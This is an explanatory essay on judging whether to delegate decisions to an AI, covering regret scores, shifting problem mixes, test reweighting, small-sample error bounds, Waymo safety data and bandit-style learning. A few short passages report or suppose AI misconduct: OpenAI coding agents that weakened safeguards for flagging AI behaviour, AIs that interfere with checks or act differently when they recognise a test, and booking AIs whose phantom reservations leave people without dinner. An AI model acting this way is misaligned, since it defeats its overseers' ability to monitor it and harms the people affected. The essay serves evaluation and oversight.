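Regret is not a useful guide when the AI and the principal face different problems. If an AI can reach only one box, which always holds 0.5, and opens it, its regret is zero. Alice's regret over her three boxes is 2.56, but she earns 0.67 on average, more than the AI's 0.5.

Herrmann and colleagues try to solve this with a *net score*, the same measure of losses minus gains that they apply to the noisy expert, where lower is better. Write A for the average winnings from accepted gambles, B for the average losses from accepted gambles, and M for the average winnings missed by refusing. Losses are B + M, gains are A, and the expected payoff is A − B, so

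net score = (B + M) − A = M − (A − B) = missed gains − expected payoff.

The score therefore counts a missed gain twice, as it did when Bob was the noisy expert. The AI with the single box misses nothing and scores −0.5. Alice misses 0.56 on average because she leaves the third box shut when it holds 2 or 3. Her score is 0.56 − 0.67 = −0.11. If Alice went by the scores, she would delegate and lose about 0.17 per box.

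The score can rank choices wrongly even on a single shared problem. Take a bet that wins 10 with a probability of 40% and loses 10 otherwise. Accepting it has an expected payoff of −2 and a score of 2. Refusing it has an expected payoff of 0 but a score of 4, because of the missed gain. Accepting therefore gets the better score despite its lower expected payoff.

With the five boxes, the score correctly ranks Bob (−1.57) ahead of Alice (−0.11), but it exaggerates his lead as 1.46 instead of 1.23. This matters because Herrmann and colleagues suggest that Bob could charge any fee smaller than Alice's margin and she would still gladly delegate. If Alice calculated the margin from the scores and agreed to pay 1.3 per box, she would keep only 0.6, less than the 0.67 she could earn alone.

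### The $50 fee

A fee also reveals the problem in another of their examples. Alice's box is equally likely to hold −$400, $25, $100 or $225. The average is −$12.50, so she leaves it shut and gets nothing. As before, Bob first rules out one value that Alice's box doesn't hold. He also weighs money differently, taking the square root of each amount and keeping its sign, so the four values count as −20, 5, 10 and 15 for him. There are twelve equally likely cases, three for each value he might rule out.

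| Value Bob rules out | His expected utility | His choice | Alice's payoffs added over the three cases, before any fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| −$400 | 10 | Open | $350 |
| $25 | 1.67 | Open | −$75 |
| $100 | 0 | Leave shut | $0 |
| $225 | −1.67 | Leave shut | $0 |

The payoffs in the twelve cases add up to $275, so Alice would gain $22.92 on average by delegating to Bob if he charged nothing. But he charges $50. Herrmann and colleagues deduct this fee in their table of outcomes only when Bob opens the box, which he does in six cases. The total then falls to −$25, or about −$2.08 per case, so Alice would do better to keep the decision and get nothing. The paper's description of a fixed fee for delegating implies that she pays whatever Bob does, in which case she loses $27.08 on average. The most she should pay is $22.92 per decision or $45.83 per box he opens.

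(Even the $22.92 depends on how Bob breaks a tie. When he rules out $100, his expected utility is exactly zero, and under the general rule that Herrmann and colleagues give for accepting gambles he would open the box. Alice's gain from a free delegate would then be $10.42.)

Herrmann and colleagues nevertheless conclude that Alice should delegate despite the fee, but they support this with two different sets of scores. Bob scores −700/12 and Alice −150/12 in the main text, while Bob scores −400/12 and Alice 750/12 in the appendix. Bob's −700/12 is his score without the fee, although they describe it as his score after Alice has paid. Alice's 750/12 comes from an arithmetic error that converts her average avoided loss of $100 into 300/12 instead of 1200/12. Correcting it gives −150/12, as in the main text. Herrmann and colleagues kept the main text's figures in the version published in conference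 proceedings in 2026.

All these scores also count avoided losses as gains, contrary to the definition of the net score. Under that definition, Bob scores 400/12 with the fee and Alice scores 1050/12. Bob's lower score still makes him look better, because the score penalises Alice for the $87.50 she misses on average by never opening the box.

If everyone faces the same problems, counting avoided losses makes the score rank decision-makers correctly. The score then equals the payoff from accepting every gamble, which is the same for everyone, minus twice the decision-maker's actual payoff. This is why the main text's figures would support delegating to Bob if he worked for free. But when the problems differ, the payoff from accepting every gamble differs too, so an AI could look excellent merely by attracting terrible offers and turning them down. For example, an AI whose only box always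 loses 10 would score −10 by leaving it shut, and earn nothing. That beats Alice's score of −1.22 on her three boxes, even though she would earn 0.67.

Calculating either version requires the same payoffs and probabilities as calculating expected payoff. A principal who has them should compare the expected payoffs directly.

### When delegation changes the problems

In the boxes example, Alice knows in advance which boxes Bob can reach. In practice, using the AI may change the mix of problems it meets. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers mostly train and test AI systems as if the world would not react to them. Once a system is in use, people change their behaviour, organisations change their rules, and other AI systems adapt. In the paper's hypothetical example, three competing booking AIs learn to make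 phantom restaurant reservations to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' own AIs respond by overbooking, and hundreds of people go without dinner while tables stand empty, even though each AI does well by its own objective.

If others react in this way, μ_delegate depends on how the AI decides. Trivedi and colleagues argue that the harder an AI exploits a pattern in past data, the more reason it gives others to break the pattern, so a more capable system may disturb its surroundings more. They support this with formal reasoning and examples, not measurements. They expect ordinary methods to keep working in narrow domains. For instance, letting an AI choose which of the repair firm's machines to repair doesn't make the machines fail more often.

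It helps to divide the effect of delegating into two parts:

change in expected payoff = (AI's payoff − principal's payoff, both over μ_self) + (AI's payoff over μ_delegate − AI's payoff over μ_self).

The first part is how much better the AI would handle the principal's present problems. The second is the effect of the new mix of problems, which a test on past problems can't detect. With the five boxes, the first part is zero and the second is 1.23.

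### People hand over new kinds of task

When an AI makes some kinds of work easier, people give it work they would otherwise have left undone. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, and on average they estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened without it. Examples included dashboards, documentation and exploratory work that would have taken too long by hand. The estimate is rough because the *Claude at Work Survey* offered only five answers, each covering 20 percentage points. The staff also knew that their employer could see each person's answers.

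The company's records are better evidence that the mix changed. In a sample of 200,000 Claude Code transcripts from February and August 2025, the share involving building new features rose from 14% to 37%, and the share involving design or planning rose from 1% to 10%. Anyone who judged Claude in February on that month's mix would have given design and planning almost no weight. The sample measures shares, not amounts, so it doesn't show whether staff did less of anything else. Staff may have handed over harder tasks because the models improved, or teams may simply have changed how they used the tool.

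Data from OpenAI suggests something similar among its customers. Chin and Richmond (2026), in *Work at the Frontier*, classified more than 800,000 work messages that people in the US sent to ChatGPT. Of these, 16.8% concerned tasks that traditionally belong to another occupation, or 43.5% when generic tasks such as writing emails were excluded. A salesperson who asks for help with a spreadsheet may have been doing that task for years, so these figures don't measure new work as directly as Anthropic's survey. However, OpenAI's *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026) adds that tasks from outside people's usual jobs can become a regular part of how they use AI.

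The tasks are also getting longer. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) covers Codex, an agent that began as a programming tool. By May 2026, about a quarter of the individual users in its sample had given Codex at least one task that a language model estimated would take a person more than eight hours. Among OpenAI staff in business roles, engineering or coding made up over a quarter of the work they did with Codex.

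Most workers have seen less change than the staff of AI companies. The research group Epoch AI and the pollster Ipsos surveyed 2,021 people from 3 to 5 March 2026, according to CoinGeek's *AI adoption rises*. About 21% of employed AI users said AI had led them to take on new tasks, and nearly three quarters said it had not, according to The News International's *27% of workers say AI replaces some job tasks*.

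Work that nobody did before is probably worth less than the work people already did, so adding it tends to affect the payoff as the box worth 0.1 does. Suppose a team gives an AI 73 tasks a month, each worth $100, then adds 27 more worth $20 each. The average falls from $100 to $78.40, while the total rises from $7,300 to $7,840. A manager who watched only the average would think the AI was getting worse. Adding the tasks is still a mistake if checking each one takes more than $20 of somebody's time.

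New tasks may also be harder to check, since people use AI for work they don't know how to do themselves. A security engineer at Anthropic described one of Claude's proposals as "really smart in the dangerous way", and thought only somebody with experience would have recognised the danger. Good results under expert supervision are therefore weak evidence of how an AI will do when people without that expertise use it.

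### Opponents look for the weak points

Customers, suppliers and competitors may learn where an AI decides badly and bring it more of those problems. The repair firm's overconfident AI will pay up to $900 to repair a machine it marks "90%", although the repair is worth only $800 to the firm. A contractor who discovered this could quote $890 for every job. The AI would accept for half the machines, and the firm's average cost, including breakdowns among the rest, would be $545 per machine. With the manager deciding, the average cost never exceeds $500, because the manager turns down any quote above that. The AI would therefore cost the firm at least $45 more per job than the manager, even though it saves $40 per job when prices are evenly spread.

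Correcting the AI's probabilities to 80% and 20% would remove this weakness, because the AI would then do at least as well as the manager at every price. That standard is valuable protection when somebody else chooses the prices, though it may seem unnecessarily strict when they arrive at random.

In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an AI called Claudius ran a small shop in the company's offices, and staff looked for its weaknesses. With newer models and better tools, it became much better at finding stock and setting prices for customers who dealt with it in good faith, and it had few loss-making weeks. But its eagerness to please still made it vulnerable to adversarial customers. Staff grew tired of pressing it for discounts, largely because they had moved on to other tricks, such as trying to buy gold bars below the market price. Its record on discount requests would have been a poor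 guide to how it would handle later requests.

Anthropic later handed the shop to reporters at the Wall Street Journal. Their account, *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025, listed under AI Incident Database), puts the loss at hundreds of dollars. Both groups were deliberately testing the AI, so an ordinary shop would probably face fewer attempts like these. But people who stood to make real money might try harder than colleagues having fun.

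Once a weakness is known, exploiting it can quickly become common. Suppose an AI earns $2 on each ordinary request and loses $100 whenever somebody uses a particular trick. If one request in a thousand uses the trick, the AI earns about $1.90 per request on average. If more than about 2% of requests use it, the AI loses money overall.

According to *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026), people exploit a weakness in a decision system only if they can change something about themselves enough to alter the outcome, and the change is worth the effort or expense. A hotel guest who could get a $50 refund by inventing a complaint has a good reason to try, but much less reason if the AI asks for evidence that would cost $60 to fake. Some reactions are welcome. For example, a loan applicant who learns the criteria might pay off a debt and become a safer borrower.

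Retraining the AI as soon as people adapt to it may not stop them from gaming it. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (2025) presents a mathematical model of users and institutions adapting to one another. In the model, faster retraining can lead to a state in which gaming by unqualified users prevails. Better detection of gaming helps, and so does telling people what they could change to get a better decision.

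### Earlier actions create later problems

An AI can also change its own future problems. Some staff in Anthropic's survey spent more time on tasks when they used Claude, generally, they said, because they had to debug and clean up its code. Claudius created a problem for itself when it held a vote to name the AI that would be its chief executive. It believed an employee's unsupported claim about how colleagues had voted, then confused choosing a name with choosing a chief executive, and announced that a member of staff had won the job. The experimenters had to restore the AI they had picked.

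The regret and payoff formulas treat each problem as a separate draw from a fixed distribution, and Herrmann and colleagues leave sequences of decisions to later work. If the principal can trace a later problem to an earlier decision, the simplest correction is to include the consequences in the earlier decision's payoff. Code that saves $300 today but will need $80 of repairs on average is worth $220. If the decisions are too interconnected to do this, the principal has to compare results over whole months or years under each arrangement.

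In the hotel, the AI earns $100 on a room price and $30 on a refund claim, while the manager earns $60 and $50. Suppose half the decisions are refund claims when the manager is in charge. On that mix, the AI would average $65 per decision and the manager $55. But the AI's prices attract guests who cancel more often, so under the AI refund claims make up 65% of the decisions, while the number of decisions stays the same. This lowers the AI's average to $54.50, so the hotel loses 50 cents per decision by delegating. The manager could easily miss this loss, because the manager would average only $53.50 on the new mix, and a comparison on those problems would wrongly favour keeping the AI.

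## How can the principal estimate the problems and the AI's performance on them?

The hotel manager could calculate that delegating loses 50 cents per decision only because the example supplied every figure. A real manager has to estimate how often each kind of problem will arise and how well the AI will do on it. It helps to make these estimates separately because they rely on different evidence. The hotel's own records show how many refund claims it receives, while evidence about the AI may come from tests that other people ran on other problems.

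The AI's expected payoff depends on how common each kind of problem is for the principal, but a test's overall result is an average over the tester's mix of problems. A principal with a different mix needs separate results for each kind of problem, and can then average them using their own shares instead of the tester's, which is called *reweighting*.

### Reweighting test results

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's AI agents completed research tasks from its staff. The estimated success rates were 79% for tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% for launching the runs, and 25% for writing code for the systems that serve finished models to users. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the 79% and 25% figures cover 1 August to 18 October and count only tasks that the agents completed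 without human intervention.

Suppose a team expects four fifths of its tasks to be monitoring and one fifth to be serving code. It should predict a success rate of

0.8 × 79% + 0.2 × 25% = 68%.

A team with the opposite mix should predict 36% from the same agents.

A success rate is not yet a payoff. Suppose that a missed fault in a training run wastes $200 of computing time, while bad code costs $60 because an engineer has to read and reject it:

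| | Monitoring a run | Writing serving code |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 79% | 25% |
| Gain from a success | $40 | $500 |
| Loss from a failure | $200 | $60 |
| Expected payoff | −$10.40 | $80 |

The first team would now gain an average of $7.68 per task from the agents, and the second team $61.92, about eight times as much despite its much lower success rate. Each team would still have to compare its figure with what its own staff would earn on the same tasks.

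Reweighting assumes that tasks of one kind are about as hard in use as they were in the test. OpenAI's researchers chose which tasks to hand over, so the 79% describes monitoring jobs they thought suitable for an agent. Their choices also affect trends. Between March and October, the agents' success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% to 46%, but OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assigned, according to EconoTimes. A team that moved from the second mix above to the first would see its success rate rise from 36% to 68% even if the agents didn't improve.

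Narrower categories reduce this problem, but each contains fewer tests. Broad categories can hide large differences in success rates. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure, a much narrower range than 25% to 79%.

### Estimating the mix

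The principal can estimate the mix from a record of past problems. If 10 of a team's last 50 tasks involved serving code, its best estimate of the share is 20%, but with so few tasks the true share could easily be anywhere from 9% to 31%. The predicted success rate would be 74% at the low end of that range and 62% at the high end. A careful count matters most when the agents' results differ widely between kinds of task. If they did equally well at both kinds, an error in the mix wouldn't change the prediction.

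A team can also use the mix to decide what to test. To estimate the average payoff as precisely as possible, it should test each kind of task in proportion to that kind's share of the work multiplied by the standard deviation of its payoff. With an 80/20 mix and the payoffs in the table, serving code makes up only 20% of the tasks but should get 38 of every 100 tests, because more money depends on each result.

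Future problems may be of kinds that don't appear in past records. In 1953, I. J. Good published a method, which he credited to Alan Turing, for estimating how often this will happen. The chance that the next problem is of a new kind is roughly the share of past problems whose kind has come up exactly once. If 12 of a hotel's last 200 requests were of kinds that came up only once, about 6% of future requests will be of kinds the hotel has never seen, and for which it probably has no test results. The estimate doesn't include requests that the hotel gets only because it delegated.

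### What a clean record proves

Suppose the hotel's AI handles 300 test claims without a serious mistake, such as sending a guest somebody else's card details. If it makes serious mistakes at a rate f, and the tests are independent, the chance of a clean record in n tests is

(1 − f)ⁿ.

This falls to 5% when f is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 300 tests, 3/n is 1%. An AI with a higher rate would have less than a 5% chance of producing a clean record, so the hotel can say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 1%.

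The AI may never make such a mistake, but the record doesn't rule out a rate high enough to matter. If each serious mistake costs $5,000, a rate of 1% costs $50 per decision. When room prices and refunds were equally common, the AI beat the manager by only $10 per decision, not counting such mistakes. To rule out a loss of more than $10 per decision from them, the hotel would need 3 × 5,000/10 = 1,500 tests without a serious mistake. A single mistake in n tests raises the upper limit on the rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so one mistake in 300 tests is consistent with a rate of up to 1.6%.

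The limit applies only to the mix of problems in the test. Suppose 240 of the 300 claims were routine and 60 were disputed. The AI might make all its mistakes on disputed claims, and 60 tests without a mistake are consistent with an error rate of up to 5% on those. If 80% of the hotel's actual claims are disputed, the overall error rate could be 4%, well above the rule's 1% limit.

The tests must also be independent. Three hundred copies of one claim with different names filled in are closer to a single test, because an AI that handles one copy correctly will probably handle them all correctly. If the supplier replaces the model, the hotel can rely on the earlier tests only to the extent that the new model behaves like the old one.

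### The record of self-driving cars

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. Crashes on American roads were killing 1.09 people per 100 million miles. Self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were no more deadly. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would need about twelve and a half years.

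By the end of June 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo had almost covered that distance, with 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver. Even without a single death, a record of that length would show only that the death rate was no higher than about 1.1 per 100 million miles, roughly the human rate in the RAND calculation. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes that Waymo still has too few miles to report fatal crashes separately.

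Performance can be estimated sooner when the events being counted are more common. Waymo calculates that its cars had 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%. This implies about 185 crashes instead of about 1,030, and with numbers that large, the true reduction could only be between about 79% and 85%, allowing for chance. For crashes with serious injuries or deaths, the reduction is 95%, or 55 crashes according to Clubic. This implies about three crashes instead of 58, and with so few, the true reduction could be anywhere from 85% to 99%.

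These ranges allow for chance, but not for errors in the human figure. Waymo bases that figure on police reports and adjusts it by 32% because people don't report every crash with injuries. Without the adjustment, the reduction would still be above 70%. The comparison covers only city streets, so it is not evidence about motorways.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, made its own comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers, using about 50 million of Waymo's miles. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*, the cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile of the kind that people usually report to the police. Their crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.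 For someone who wants to use a car in San Francisco, the 35% figure is a better guide than the 68% average.

Few principals have evidence this good. Human drivers cover enough miles in the same cities to provide a comparison, but a firm that hands its correspondence to an AI may have no record of how often its own staff write something damaging.

### Guessing from a few examples

Most people who use an AI try it on a few problems and guess how it will do on others. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan studied these guesses in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024). They asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how a model had answered a different question, and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 responses, using questions from 79 kinds of task.

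For most pairs of questions chosen at random, people didn't change their estimate. Wrong answers changed their estimates more often than right ones did, and some of their inferences were mistaken. For example, people who saw a correct answer to a problem about consumer spending became more confident that the model could do a basic arithmetic problem, which Llama-2 then got wrong.

Mistakes like this can leave a user worse off with a more capable model. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user might trust the first model only with arithmetic and the second with all of mathematics. If there are 100 questions of each kind, the first model correctly answers all 100 questions the user gives it, and the second answers 200 of 300. The second has the lower success rate, but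 the user is worse off with it only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good.

Vafa and colleagues then compared eight models, using a program trained on the responses to predict what people would expect of each. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4, the most capable of the eight, matched people's expectations best. When users would rely on a model only if they were at least 99% sure it would answer correctly, GPT-4 came last. But the difference was small. On questions that a model got wrong, people would have given both GPT-4 and the much weaker Alpaca a little over a 60% chance of being right. The result is better evidence that people expect too much of models in general than that they are more easily misled by strong ones.

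All eight models are now old, and Vafa and colleagues expected people's guesses to change with experience. A principal can avoid much of the guesswork by testing the AI on the kinds of problems it will handle.

### Predicting results on untested problems

When there are too many kinds of problem to test, a principal can look for features that predict success. The simplest is a task's length, measured by the time a person would need to do it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates how long a task can be before a model's success rate falls to some level, such as 80%. For Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, the estimate was about four hours.

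Predictions of this kind can fail badly outside the tests that produced them. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares them with data on research work inside two AI companies. Agents succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, and the OpenAI figure already includes Naam's allowance for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Extrapolations from METR's tests gave lengths 41 and 33 times greater. Part of the gap arises because METR's figures are based on how long tasks take a generally skilled programmer, and a specialist might be up to ten times faster. Even after a tenfold correction, the predicted lengths would be three or four times too long.

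Length is a crude guide, since OpenAI's agents did much better at monitoring than at writing serving code. ADeLe, a method from 2025, rates each task on 18 scales for the knowledge and abilities it demands and estimates a model's abilities on the same scales. Comparing the two gives a prediction of how well the model will do on tasks that nobody has tried. The prediction can be wrong if real work is difficult in ways that the scales omit, such as when a colleague's request is vague.

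A principal may also want to predict what the AI will choose, right or wrong. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether a single number, interpreted as a model's degree of belief, could predict its decisions. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a hidden-role game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For each case they gave the model 16 prompts. Some asked how likely something was, and the rest asked for a decision, such as whether to test the patient.

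Smolin and Wilder inferred the model's belief from one set of answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked 80% to 95% of pairs of cases correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. They stayed accurate for decisions described in a new way, and even for an area not used to fit the method. A single direct question about the probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Weaker models were much less predictable and often needed a higher probability to act when the prompt described the decision as a bet.

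This result could save the repair firm a lot of testing. Suppose it has records of 200 machines that nobody repaired, so it knows which ones failed. It could ask the AI for each machine's probability of failure, then calculate the AI's average regret at any repair price, including prices the firm had never tested. This assumes that the AI acts on the probabilities it states. Based on Smolin and Wilder's findings, that assumption is much safer for strong models than for weak ones.

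The experiments covered single decisions that depended on one yes-or-no fact, so they may not apply to an agent that takes hundreds of steps. Smolin and Wilder also found that a model's belief about a case can change as it reasons. When two models each reasoned about the same case several times, differences between the lines of reasoning explained about half of the variation in the probabilities they gave. The firm should therefore ask about each machine more than once.

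### Why tests may mislead

Testers prefer tasks whose answers a program can mark. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test of agents on work that is harder to mark. A Princeton-led team gave agents the main research questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars for computing and model use. The papers' original authors reviewed the two results and rejected both. The agents had dropped promising ideas after trying them on poor or artificial data, and had ignored explicit instructions about how to divide their time.

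By the same reasoning as the 3/n rule, two failures rule out only success rates above 78%. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers. But the agents' logs show faults, such as not going back to an abandoned idea, that a test of short tasks with definite answers would probably miss.

Tests can also miss failures. TechRadar reports that apparently finished work by OpenAI's agents sometimes contained mistakes that took people a lot of effort to correct. If a checker notices only a share d of the failures, the upper limit on the failure rate after n clean tests is about 3/(n × d) instead of 3/n. With 300 tests and a checker who catches one failure in five, the limit rises from 1% to 5%. An AI that interferes with the checking could lower d further. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI reported in October that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic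 behaviour by AI.

An AI may also behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested. Suppose that only 30 of the 300 tests are realistic enough for the AI to treat them as real work. If it is always careful in the other 270, those tests don't measure how it behaves in use. Even if it passes all 30 realistic tests, its failure rate in use could still be as high as 10%. Adding more unrealistic tests would not lower this figure. The hotel would do better to copy real claims, with their spelling mistakes and missing documents, into its tests.

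The same caution applies to tests of an AI's goals. A developer might train an AI not to mislead hotel guests and then confirm with thousands of simulated guests that it doesn't. The AI would pass whether it had learned to be honest with everyone or only with guests, and the difference might not appear until it negotiated with a laundry company. To tell which it had learned, the developer has to test the AI in situations unlike those used in training.

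### Learning from use

Real use avoids some of these difficulties because it involves the problems the principal actually faces. Herrmann and colleagues suggest treating repeated delegation as a *multi-armed bandit* problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines, or arms, with unknown average payouts and learns about a machine only by playing it. For the principal, one arm is deciding alone and the other is letting the AI decide. In each round, a state of the world arises, the principal picks an arm, and the payoff counts towards that arm's average.

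A principal who always picked the arm with the better average so far could give up on a good AI after a few unlucky decisions. Herrmann and colleagues' simulations used a rule called Upper Confidence Bound, which adds a bonus for uncertainty to each average. In its standard form, with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the bonus is

√(2 × ln t / n),

where t is the number of decisions so far, n is the number made by that arm, and ln is the natural logarithm. The arm with the highest total makes the next decision.

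Suppose each decision earns between $0 and $100. After 100 decisions, the AI has made 80 and averaged $65, while the principal has made 20 and averaged $55. The AI's total is 0.65 + 0.34 = 0.99, and the principal's is 0.55 + 0.68 = 1.23. The principal's total is higher, so the principal should make the next decision. Twenty decisions are too few to be sure that the AI is better. If the averages stayed the same, the principal would make about 39 of the first 100 decisions, 880 of the first 10,000 and 1,730 of the first 100,000. The average loss from learning would fall from $3.90 per decision over the first 100 to 17 cents over the first 100,000.

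In the simulations, the rule converged on the better choice in a variety of set-ups. Herrmann and colleagues call this unsurprising, because each arm had a fixed average payoff. An AI has no fixed average payoff if its supplier keeps changing it or if its decisions change the problems that arise. The method has the practical advantage of using only the payoffs that occur. The repair firm can't find out whether a machine it repaired would otherwise have failed, so the AI's forecasts are hard to check, but the firm always knows what it spent.

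The principal can also increase the AI's authority gradually. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, combines the AI's recommendation with one from an established procedure, and changes the AI's weight as evidence about it arrives. If the AI recommends a room price of $140, the established procedure gives $120, and the AI's weight is a quarter, the hotel charges $125. The AI's stated confidence doesn't count as proof that it is reliable. In Dixon's simulations this policy did better than five simpler ones, except when the AI was persistently poor, where a rule that moved quickly back to the established procedure did best. The simulations scored every policy by the objective that Dixon's was designed to maximise, which gave it an advantage. Recommendations can also be combined this way only when they are quantities such as prices, and not when the choice is whether to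 repair a machine.

Learning from use suits low-stakes decisions because the principal bears the losses from the mistakes it learns from. Suppose an AI usually earns $2 more per decision than the principal, but once in 10,000 decisions it makes a mistake that loses $50,000. On average, it earns $3 less per decision than the principal. But there is a 90% chance that its first 1,000 decisions will include no such mistake, and the AI will then look better than the principal. The bonus for uncertainty could guard against this if the principal scaled it to the largest possible loss, but the AI would then have to make more than 12 billion decisions before the bonus shrank to $3.

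For one-off or high-impact decisions, Herrmann and colleagues therefore recommend calculating the expected payoff beforehand. But this requires an estimate of how often the $50,000 mistake occurs, and it would take 30,000 tests without that mistake just to show that the rate is no higher than one in 10,000.

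## What if the problem distribution is unknown or a rare failure would be ruinous?

Few principals could write down a full problem distribution, but many don't need one. The repair firm's AI, for example, is worth using as long as pump jobs make up less than about 62% of the work and all other prices are evenly spread. When a breakdown costs $1,000 and pumps make up a share q of the work, delegating saves

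$40 − $65 × q

per job, so the manager only has to know which side of 62% the share is on.

A manager who is unsure even of that can use the average of the possible shares, because each extra point of q reduces the saving by the same amount. If the manager thinks every share from 0% to 100% is equally likely, the average is 50%, so the expected saving is $7.50 per job and the manager should delegate. Mistakes close to the threshold also lose little money. For example, if pumps turn out to be 70% of the work, delegating loses $5.50 per job.

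The AI does worse than the manager only on jobs priced between $100 and $200 or between $800 and $900, and never by more than $50. It does better by at least $50 on jobs priced between $300 and $700. So if the firm expects at least as many jobs in that middle range as in the other two combined, it can delegate without knowing anything else about prices. It could probably check this by counting last year's invoices in each range.

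### Why an average needs some belief about the problems

A principal with no idea which problems are likely is in a much worse position. In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Wolpert and Macready (1997) compared methods of searching for a good option. In their theorem, a problem gives a score to each of a finite number of options, and a search method tries the options one at a time and can use the scores it has seen to choose the next one. When all possible problems are weighted equally, every method, including picking at random, does equally well on average after trying the same number of different options.

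Suppose a hotel has three advertisements, each of which either works or doesn't, and has time to try two. There are eight possible problems, one for each combination of working and failing advertisements. A marketer might try one advertisement and, if it fails, switch to the one least like it. That method finds a working advertisement in six of the eight problems, but so does any other method that tries two different advertisements. When every problem counts equally, the failure of one advertisement is no evidence about the others, however similar they look.

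When all possible problems are weighted equally, an AI that has learned from a million advertising campaigns would do no better than a random pick. Its experience helps only if new campaigns resemble old ones, and equal weighting rules that out.

This is consistent with the repair example, where the AI beats the manager when prices are evenly spread, because that calculation also assumes that the AI marks four machines in five correctly. Somebody who gave equal weight to every way machines might fail would have no reason to give the AI a four-in-five chance of marking the next machine correctly, whatever its record.

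Wolpert and Macready agree that no real set of problems is so featureless, but add that knowing a pattern exists doesn't help anyone who can't say what it is. Their result also holds for many uneven distributions, including any in which each option's score is drawn independently from the same distribution. A principal who compares averages therefore needs some belief about which problems are likely, though it can be as modest as "next year's machines will fail for much the same reasons as last year's".

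The theorem doesn't directly address worst cases. As Wolpert and Macready point out, one method might beat another by a wide margin on a few problems and lose narrowly on many. The repair firm could use a difference of this kind if it had no idea what its jobs would cost. The manager's expected regret is largest for a $500 repair, at $250. The AI's is never more than $100. *Minimax regret*, the rule of making the largest possible regret as small as possible, therefore favours the AI without any distribution of prices. (A firm that knows it will service only pumps should ignore this comparison, because its worst price will never arise.)

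### Full delegation or none

He and colleagues apply minimax regret to the company whose headquarters has too little experience of a new market to say how common each kind of condition is. The right investment for headquarters is θ, a number between 0 and 1. The local manager knows θ but wants to invest θ + b, where b is the manager's bias. If the actual investment is a, the regret is

(a − θ)²,

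so an error twice as large is four times as bad.

Suppose headquarters lists the permitted investments and lets the manager choose from the list. Whatever is on the list, the largest possible regret is at least the smaller of b² and 1/4. If the investment is the same in every market, the best choice is 1/2, which is wrong by 1/2 when θ is 0 or 1, so the regret reaches 1/4. If the investment varies, the manager invests at least b too much in some market, so the regret is at least b². When the manager's ideal investment for a market is on the list, the manager chooses it, and it is b more than headquarters wants.

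Headquarters achieves the smaller of the two figures by delegating fully when b is at most 1/2 and by fixing the investment at 1/2 when b is larger. No compromise between these two policies lowers the worst regret further, although some do equally well. If b is 0.3, for example, forbidding investments above 0.9 leaves the worst regret at 0.09, because the manager still overinvests by 0.3 in weaker markets. If headquarters knew how common each kind of market was, such a cap could still lower its average regret.

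### Choosing the rule at random

Headquarters can do better than any fixed list by choosing between lists at random. Suppose b is 1/2, so that the best fixed list has a worst-case regret of 1/4. With probability 1/3, headquarters sets the investment at 1/4. Otherwise, it lets the manager choose any investment from 1/2 to 1.

| Right investment θ | Regret if fixed at 1/4 | Regret if the manager chooses from 1/2 to 1 | Expected regret of the random rule |
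|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/16 | 1/4 | 3/16 |
| 1/2 | 1/16 | 1/4 | 3/16 |
| 1 | 9/16 | 0 | 3/16 |

Expected regret is lower in every other market, so mixing the two lists reduces the worst case from 1/4 to 3/16. Mixing helps because the lists do badly in different markets.

The best possible random rule has three parts. A default investment is always available, a range just above it is always forbidden, and above that gap the manager sometimes gets a free choice within an interval whose floor and ceiling vary at random. The default is

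a₀ = b × (1 − ½ × e^(1 − 1/b)),

and the worst regret is a₀². When b is 1/2, the default is 0.408, the manager may never invest between 0.408 and 0.592, and the worst regret is about 0.166.

The gap keeps the manager at the default in the weakest market, where θ is 0 and the manager wants to invest 0.5. The default and the top of the gap are equally far from 0.5, so the manager has no reason to leave the default. Without the gap, the manager would pick 0.5. He and colleagues prove that every optimal random rule has this same default and gap.

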